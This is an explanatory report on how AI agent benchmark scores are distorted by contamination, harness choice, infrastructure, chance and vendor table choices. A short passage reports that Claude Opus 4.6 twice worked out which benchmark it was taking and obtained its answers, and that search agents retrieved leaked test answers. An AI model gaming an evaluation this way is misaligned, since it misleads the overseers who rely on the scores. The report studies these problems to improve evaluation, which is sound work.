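| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

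The drops range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6 across all 11 models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of about 25 to 40, which doesn't match its own results.) To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers asked a separate group of people to try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

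This is good evidence that the two tests are about equally hard for people. The researchers infer that the models' scores fell because they could no longer rely on prior knowledge. The number of searches supports this inference, because agents finished many BrowseComp questions after only a few steps, as if they already suspected the answer, but rarely did so on the new set.

But prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the size of the drops. GLM 5.1 lost 34.1 points, although it could answer only 23.3% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four closed-book attempts. For four of the other five models with published closed-book scores, the drop was also larger than the closed-book score. The exception, MiniMax M2.5, had almost twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score but lost slightly fewer points. Partial knowledge may account for some of the difference, since a model that can't recall an answer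 may still recognise it in a search result. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find with the search service the agents used. The researchers tried only one service and acknowledge that another might give different results.

The LiveBrowseComp paper also argues that BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts how models rank on new questions. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between scores on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.79 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. The lower figure depends heavily on DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of 0.58 for all 11 models and 0.81 without DeepSeek v3.2. Leaving out that model also lowers the correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH to about 0.74. For the other ten models, BrowseComp was therefore a fairly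 good guide to relative performance on new questions, although it greatly overstated how many they would answer correctly.

### Whether prior knowledge is a flaw

For questions about long-established facts, a BrowseComp score that partly reflects prior knowledge is reasonable evidence of how useful an agent will be. An agent that makes good guesses about where to look needs fewer searches, just as a historian looking for an obscure treaty starts with some idea of the period and the likely archives. A person who wants a correct answer won't mind that the agent suspected it before searching.

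The score is much weaker evidence that an agent can find something it doesn't know, such as a security flaw disclosed last week or a decision in a company's private files. Han, Mankikar and colleagues, who studied leaks in search tests at Scale AI, argue that people use search agents mainly to get up-to-date information and in-depth reports. If so, many of the questions people ask are closer to LiveBrowseComp's than to BrowseComp's, at least in how recent the facts are.

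Prior knowledge becomes a problem when an agent uses it in place of evidence. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive since Model X was trained. Asked who holds the job, the model searches, finds an old article that matches its training data, and ignores a newer one announcing the successor. The same habit would often produce correct answers on BrowseComp, where the facts don't change.

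A benchmark could discourage this by accepting an answer only if the agent cites a document that supports it. Agents could still use what they know to decide where to look. Chen and colleagues already measure part of this, since their labels show how many of the supporting documents an agent retrieved were also cited. With the better retriever, GPT-5 cited 77% of the supporting documents it retrieved and Claude Opus 4 cited 72%. gpt-oss-120B cited only 56%, even though it answered more questions correctly than Opus 4. Someone who needs to check an agent's work might reasonably prefer Opus 4 to gpt-oss-120B.

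### Finding the test itself

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an agent's search results include the test's questions and answers. The researchers ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They then checked the agents' search results for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their datasets there, but other users had reposted the questions and answers openly.

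The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, between 1.9% and 4.2% of those in GPQA, and about 1% of those in SimpleQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

The agents did better on the leaked questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the leaked questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which shows that the copies on Hugging Face had helped. The effect on the overall score was small, because even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would lower it by only half a point.

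This probably understates the problem for those agents, because the researchers counted only copies on one site, and only those with the benchmark's name in their address. Papers and blog posts also quote test questions. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower when the researchers restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Leaks on other sites may explain some of that difference, but the restriction also removes legitimate new information, and it depends on the search service having the right date for each page. GPQA scores barely changed in any of these tests, even without search, presumably because the agents could answer most of the questions anyway.

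The 3% figure doesn't apply to every agent. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

The copies in Scale AI's experiment simply appeared in the search results. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an improved check for cheating had flagged 11 BrowseComp problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in unintended ways while working as a team of agents. In two cases, the model went further by working out which benchmark it was taking and obtaining the answers, according to Anthropic's statement as quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026).

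Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The model solved eight of them, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have been 85.94%. Anthropic did apply that stricter rule to the model's best single-agent result. It marked the three problems that the new check flagged as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

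Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended more on the leaks. The check flagged 11 of its problems too, but the model solved only five of them again without the leaked material, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Its multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

These corrections are too small to change judgments of how well either model searches. The two deliberate cases matter more for future tests, because testers can no longer assume that agents will find leaked answers only by accident. The count is a minimum, as it is for agents that cheat on program-graded tasks, because Anthropic's earlier check missed some of the cases and the new one may have missed others.

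### Blocking, freezing and refreshing

The simplest remedy is a blocklist, which stops an agent from opening known sources of leaked answers and lets testers keep using the live web. However, testers can only block leaks they know about. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic therefore used a blocklist and also had another model review every transcript, and staff checked the attempts it flagged. An improved version of this check later found three more cases of cheating, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Han and colleagues recommend using several kinds of filter together and publishing the details, so that readers can judge what a score excludes.

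A frozen collection of documents protects better against leaked answers during the test, as long as the collection itself contains none. It also gives every agent the same material and lets other researchers repeat the experiment exactly. But BrowseComp-Plus reuses BrowseComp's questions, so a model may still have learned the answers in training. Its collection also consists mostly of text and leaves out the interactive pages and multimedia found on the real web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) offers a larger frozen alternative. It identifies 232 BrowseComp questions that an agent can answer from English Wikipedia alone, but a model may have learned the answers to these existing questions in training too.

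New questions keep models from relying on knowledge from training, as the closed-book scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp show. This protection fades because later models will train on material from the 90 days the questions cover. The benchmark's owners then have to pay people to write and check another set, and scores on the two sets won't be directly comparable. Rerunning a few older models on each new set would help, since a change in their scores would show that the difficulty had changed.

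A benchmark can combine frozen documents with new questions. LiveBrowseComp already has archived snapshots. If it also labelled the supporting documents for each new question, as Chen and colleagues did for the older ones, testers could compare retrievers and agents on facts that the models had not yet learned. For now, a developer choosing between two retrievers needs a frozen collection, while a newsroom choosing an agent to follow current events would learn more from recent questions on the live web.

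## How test conditions and chance move a score

On BrowseComp-Plus, a better retriever alone raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. Researchers have also kept the model fixed while changing the harness, the company that hosts the model, the machine or the budget. Some of these changes move a score by about one point and others by more than 20. Scores also vary by chance, so the same agent rarely gets exactly the same score twice on the same tasks.

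### Changing the harness

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It considers the harness the most influential choice in setting up an agent test. When Epoch AI upgraded its own harness in February 2026 and re-ran key models, their scores rose significantly. It changed the environments and token limits at the same time, so the new harness may account for only part of the increase.

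OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell a coding harness built for their own models. Readers can compare these harnesses with Terminus 2, the reference harness, using the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | Test | Terminus 2 | Company's own harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
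| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | +12.4 |
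| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | +14.7 |

The company's own harness usually adds three to five points, but the smaller GPT-5.4 models gain far more and Gemini 3 Pro loses eight.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from using these products instead of METR's two usual general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results, while Triframe has one subagent give advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of repeated resamples of METR's results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Part of the reason may be that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

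Studies that average over many models make the harness look less important. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst language models, compared with nine points between the best and worst harnesses. However, this calculation assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model. A harness that raises one model's score by five points and lowers another's by five would have an average effect of zero. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore estimates the interaction between model and harness separately.

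Shares of variance are also easy to misread. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explains 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. A small share can still reflect a large gap in success rates, because the outcomes of individual attempts vary so much. If about half of all attempts succeed, two models whose success rates differ by 16 percentage points would account for 2.7% of the variance, and two harnesses that differ by five or six points would account for 0.3%.

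The largest gaps between harnesses may partly reflect faults in the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a study in which a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who had used only the minimal adapter might have blamed the harness for the low score.

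### Where the model runs

Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and a widely used standard one.

Several companies may host the same open model, and some do it better than others. Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that scores differed for every model, especially recently released ones. Some providers cut answers short or refused requests when busy. One provider never received the effort setting, so its "low", "medium" and "high" results were the same. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, so the score differences partly reflect unreliable service. The gap can be small when a service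 works well. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found a maximum difference of 1.2 points between providers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Processors and memory

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources. The strictest level gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power and stopped any task as soon as it exceeded them. The most generous had no cap. The same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, scored six points higher with no cap than at the strictest level.

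Raising the resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points because the agent could now use methods that the limits had ruled out. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

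The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits by Anthropic's method and now allows eight hours per task, so frontier models rarely run out of time.

### Effort, budget and extra agents

Longer reasoning usually improves an agent's score, up to a point. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), increasing an agent's reasoning allowance from 256 to 8,192 tokens raised its success rate on website tasks from about 24% to 32.5%, but nearly tripled the waiting time. Doubling the allowance to 16,384 tokens lowered the success rate to about 26%. These figures come from only three repeated experiments, so the drop may be due to chance.

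The total token budget matters only if the agent would otherwise run out. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens per attempt instead of 8 million, and its time horizon barely changed. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that success on coding tasks levelled off or fell among the attempts that used the most tokens. Agents keep going when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that a larger budget does harm. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. Measuring the budget's effect requires an experiment that runs the same tasks under different limits.

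Adding agents can raise scores too, by about three to five points for two Claude models on BrowseComp, though the teams of agents may also have used more compute. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on making AI software run faster, compares one long run with the best of several shorter runs that together use the same computing time. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with it on three and with the shorter runs on the other three. The better way to use a fixed amount of computing time can therefore depend on the model and the task.

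### Scores as curves

A single score shows how a model did under one time limit, which can mislead because a different limit may change which model leads. *Infrathon* reports that Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 on the benchmark's ranking measure after a quarter of the allotted time. At the halfway point, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and it stayed ahead at later checks.

A curve of score against cost lets readers find the result for their own budget and see whether spending more would help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to draw it. Each attempt counts as zero until the token count at which it first reached its final score, and keeps that score from then on. The curve shows the average over all attempts at each token count. On most of the paper's benchmarks, an attempt gets full credit if any of its submissions is correct, so the curve, like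 pass@k, can overstate what someone would get without an answer key to pick out the correct one.

Models and harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A harness can also increase token use on one test and reduce it on another. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports higher scores for its harness on both OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 3.6 times as many output tokens on the first and 24% fewer tokens overall on the second.

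Prices change, so a curve of score against dollars soon goes out of date. A curve of score against tokens stays useful for longer, though token counts may leave out reasoning that a company keeps hidden. Some benchmarks now include such curves. For example, Senior SWE-Bench has plots of its top models at several effort levels (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*).

### One shared harness or each model's best

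A tester who wants to compare models can run them all in the same simple harness, so that differences between harnesses can't explain the results and other people can repeat the test cheaply. Epoch AI adds that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis adopted Terminal-Bench 4.0, it switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that isn't tied to any company's models, according to an Artificial Analysis post reproduced by The Code.

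But people who pay for Codex or Claude Code use a model in the product's own harness rather than a minimal one, so the relevant score for them is the whole product's. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* measures this by scoring pairs of models and harnesses.

Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, in two harnesses. It scored 34.4% in the harness its developers had used to train it and 31.4% in a minimal one that was new to it.

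The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% when the Center for AI Safety ran both in the same harness, Terminus 2. In the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Other conditions may also have differed, since the center blocked access to GitHub and hid each project's later history, where agents could have found the fixes. The shared-harness result is more useful to a developer who plans to build a simple agent, while a comparison of the products is more useful to someone choosing a subscription. Reporting both costs more but shows how much a model depends on its harness.

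### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole set. For n tasks with one attempt each and a pass rate of p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 84% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the standard error is about one point and the margin is ±2 points.

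Repeated attempts at the same task make the margin of error harder to calculate. Artificial Analysis runs each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Suppose a model scores 50%. If every task is a coin flip for it, the 198 attempts are independent, so the standard error is √(0.25/198), or 3.6 points, and the margin is ±7. If the model always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, the second and third attempts add no information. With only 66 independent results, the standard error is √(0.25/66), or 6.2 points, and the margin is ±12. Real models fall in between, probably closer to ±12, since repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result in METR's data.

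The leading scores in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* are much closer together than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. These correspond to 133, 129 and 127 passes out of 198 attempts, so first and third place are six passes apart.

The margin is even wider when tasks come in related groups. The maths benchmark MGSM contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

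Readers also need to know what a published margin of error covers. Epoch AI's charts show one standard error, about half the width of a 95% margin. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 a score of 83.4% ± 2.2 from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. A 95% margin that allowed for the choice of tasks would be at least ±3.5, even if all 445 attempts were independent. The ±2.2 must therefore be something narrower, such as one standard error or a margin that covers only the variation between runs on these 89 tasks. Time horizons have wide intervals, such as 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a METR evaluation.

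### More runs or more tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much chance alone changes a score. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), and ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model produce the same output every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware still made runs diverge. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and broke the code, while the second searched more widely and fixed the bug. Setting the temperature to zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's score in the minimal harness from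 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

Repeating the test is safer, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. In Miller's formula, the variance of a score is

(Var(x) + σ²/K)/n

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, Var(x) is how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and σ² is the average variance between runs on the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, whereas extra tasks shrink both. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. The formula then gives these margins for a score of 50%:

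| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | ±12.1 |
| 66 | 3 | ±9.0 |
| 66 | 10 | ±7.6 |
| 66 | Unlimited | ±7.0 |
| 198 | 1 | ±7.0 |

One attempt at each of 198 tasks is as informative about a model's general ability as unlimited attempts at 66. Repeated attempts are more useful for measuring how reliable an agent is. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that started from the same state.

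Repeated runs also help when comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs for a one-point difference. The calculation doesn't account for the choice of tasks, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the better agent would keep its lead on other code.

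### Comparing task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task gives a more precise result than comparing only their overall scores. Suppose Model X passes 220 of 400 tasks (55%) and Model Y passes 200 (50%), with one attempt each. If a tester treats the scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the five-point difference is ±6.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But suppose both models passed the same 180 tasks and failed the same 160. Of the other 60, X alone passed 40 and Y alone passed 20. The tester can score each task 1 if only X passed, −1 if only Y passed and 0 otherwise, then calculate the standard error of the average. This reduces the margin to ±3.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

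Pairing works because models tend to find the same tasks hard. It can't rescue a very small test, though. Take two models whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. With 66 tasks and three runs each, Miller's formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 730 tasks, even if each model's result on a task never varied. (Miller gives 969 because of an arithmetic slip in the paired variance.)

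### Picking the best result

Choosing the best of several results, as Zapier does with effort settings, can inflate a score by a few points. Suppose a company tries five effort settings on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and all five are equally good. With three runs per task and the same even spread of difficulty, random variation between runs gives each setting's score a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest of the five scores will, on average, be 3.4 points above the true score. An equally good rival model tested at only one setting will therefore appear to be behind, on average. Choosing the best of several harnesses, prompts or providers creates the same bias.

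Reporting only the best run can mislead even more when results vary widely. The main results chart in Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's CEO-Bench shows each model's best run of three, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies appear only in another chart.

A tester can avoid the bias by choosing the setting on one group of tasks and reporting its score on another. Rerunning the best-scoring setting on the same tasks and reporting only the new result removes the luck of the first run, but the setting may still happen to suit those tasks.

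### What a result has to state

In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's 16 runs of the same test averaged 55%. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Others can reproduce a score only if the report includes at least the following facts, shown here for Model X's 54%.

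| Fact | Entry for Model X |
|---|---|
| Model | October version, high effort, default temperature, developer's own API |
| Harness | Name and version, published prompt, one agent, shell tool only |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, all 89 tasks |
| Limits per attempt | 15 minutes, 2 million tokens, no internet access |
| Machine | 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory reserved, stopped above 12 GB |
| Grading | Version of the tests; crashes, refusals and cheating count as failures |
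| Summary | pass@1 over five runs per task, standard error of 4.5 points across tasks |
| Selection | Best of three effort settings, then run again |
| Cost | Average tokens, time and price per attempt |

The machine has two memory figures, the amount reserved and the maximum allowed, because Anthropic found that an agent can crash during a brief spike in memory use if the two are equal. The number of tasks matters because testers often leave some out. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks.

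A version number can also show whether two scores are comparable. The first digit of Terminal-Bench's version number now goes up when a change to the tasks or their environment requires testers to rerun the agents. The second goes up when only the grading has changed, so testers can regrade saved attempts. The third goes up when a change leaves old results valid.

Publishing the result of every attempt, along with the overall score, would let other people calculate the standard error and compare models task by task.

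## Comparison tables published by AI companies

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a table or chart comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of rival models. These tables are observational evidence rather than controlled experiments, because not only the model but also the harness, effort setting and tester can differ between columns. The company also chooses which benchmarks to include.

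### How little the tables overlap

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) presents a dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, that lists every benchmark 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models during 2025. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, four Chinese companies and one non-profit institute. The researchers read each model's main announcement by hand, leaving out technical papers and system cards (the long documents on testing and safety that accompany many releases). After merging different names for the same test, they counted 231 benchmarks.

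Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers had chosen their benchmarks independently, two randomly picked announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the fifteenth most common benchmark less than 3% of the time.

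The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates how hard it is to compare models. It weights a benchmark that one company used once the same as AIME 2025, and the dataset includes models that produce images, sound or video, whose makers have no reason to report a maths score. Someone comparing two leading chatbots would usually have found a few tests reported for both.

Companies that report the same benchmark might still present it as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but companies presented it as a test of coding in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agents, and in one case xAI listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks of its own.

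When companies' comparison tables share few benchmarks, several companies can look like the leader at once. Suppose two equally good models each happen to come out ahead on 20 of 40 available tests. If each company publishes 15 of its wins, both tables will be accurate and each will show that company's model winning every test, but the tables will have no tests in common.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described Fable 5.2 as setting a new bar in the sciences. Eight days later, OpenAI said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists, citing a record on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on that test but ranked Fable 5.2 first in physics reasoning, so each company could find good evidence for its claim.

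### Rows, rivals and blanks

A company has to make many decisions when it compiles a comparison table, as OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows. The table has 40 rows of scores and six columns, for two OpenAI models, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of the 80 cells for OpenAI's models are blank, compared with 89 of the 160 for rival models. Thirteen rows have no scores for any rival model.

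GPT-6 Astra has the best score on 21 of the other 27 rows, ties on one and trails on five: Humanity's Last Exam, two versions of a coding test called FrontierCode, and two combined indices from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the five lower scores. But it also called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date, although a Claude model scores higher on three of the six coding rows. The gaps on FrontierCode are under half a point and could easily be chance. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) also reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 164 on Epoch AI's coding index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

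A blank cell can mean that nobody ran the test, that the model refused to do it, or that the company left the result out. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no scores on three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have no scores on these tests, but the footnote doesn't explain why.

A benchmark left out of a table is harder to notice than a blank cell. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no GPT-6 Astra result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Kan and colleagues call GDPval the most popular general-purpose benchmark in major releases, so its absence stands out. The omission isn't evidence of a bad score, since a company may drop a test that is old or nearly saturated.

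Eight of the 40 rows are labeled "internal", and GPT-6 Astra has the best score on all eight. Outsiders can't check whether these private tasks resemble the work OpenAI trained the model to do. Four of the table's six rows on safety and alignment are internal. Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks on safety or bias in the 2025 announcements, so the six rows may be a sign of progress, although only one of them includes a rival model.

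### What the footnotes change

OpenAI's table has 17 footnotes, and several of them alter what a row means.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. According to a footnote, OpenAI used its own harness and changed two settings. EconoTimes reports that the benchmark's owner recorded 62.7% with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra would still lead with that score, since Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in OpenAI's table, but OpenAI's statement that its model saturates the test holds only for its own setup.

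**Turn and time limits.** On a set of recent software vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI says in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The higher score would reduce the ratio to 3.4, but OpenAI left 5.5% in the table. On another cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own two models. It says the change made little difference because they are fast.

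OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, while Snorkel AI lists it at 44.3%. OpenAI's row covers only the tasks that work without internet access and gives partial credit for unfinished work. Benchmark versions also change between launches. OpenAI reported results on FrontierCode 1.1 in September and on FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

**Source of rivals' scores.** The Claude scores on OSWorld come from the benchmark's owners, who used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. On BenchCAD, a design test, the Claude scores reflect three modifications by Anthropic. For the medical test HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Model judges can favour their own company's output, so GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on this test is weak evidence.

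Every score in the table is the highest the model achieved at any effort setting. Higher effort usually improves scores, but not always. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon had its best overall index score at extra-high effort, but on GDP.pdf, a visual-reasoning test, it scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high. A table of maximums would mix results from both settings, which a customer could match only by switching settings from task to task.

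### Axes and prices

Many launch charts plot scores against cost, time or tokens, and the choice of measure can affect which model looks more efficient. Artificial Analysis compared Neon with Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier model from the same family.

| Measure | Neon, extra-high effort | Carbon, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 60 |
| Cost per task | $6.44 | $7.76 |
| Time per task | About 21 minutes | About 36 minutes |
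| Output tokens per task | About 15% more than Carbon | |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $20 |

Neon looks about 40% more efficient when charted by time and 17% more efficient by cost, but less efficient by output tokens. It costs less because Google charges less per token, so the cost advantage would disappear if Google raised its price to match Carbon's.

A company can also report a model's score at one effort setting and its cost at another. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) reports that Google quoted Neon's score of 61 at extra-high effort and a 32% saving over Carbon at high effort, the default. Both figures may be correct, but they don't apply to the same setting. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the saving is 17% at extra-high effort. At high effort it is more than half if Carbon is at full price, but Neon only matches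 Carbon's score.

### One claim worked through

In November 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional projects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra led by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable.

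Suppose the full test has N tasks and Fable 5.2 has an average score of s on the N − 9 that count. Its total is then s(N − 9) marks. If the nine excluded tasks count as failures, the total stays the same but the tester divides it by N, so the score becomes

s(N − 9)/N

If Fable 5.2 had instead earned full marks on all nine tasks, its score would be (s(N − 9) + 9)/N. Any other marking of the nine gives a score between these two.

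OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor. If the September figure still held, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 59.0%. The comparison covered 150 tasks if it used only the public ones and 1,490 if it used the whole benchmark.

| N | Fable 5.2, nine as failures | Fable 5.2, nine with full marks | GPT-6.2 Astra's lead in points |
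|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 55.5% | 61.5% | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| 1,490 | 58.6% | 59.2% | 5.3 to 5.9 |

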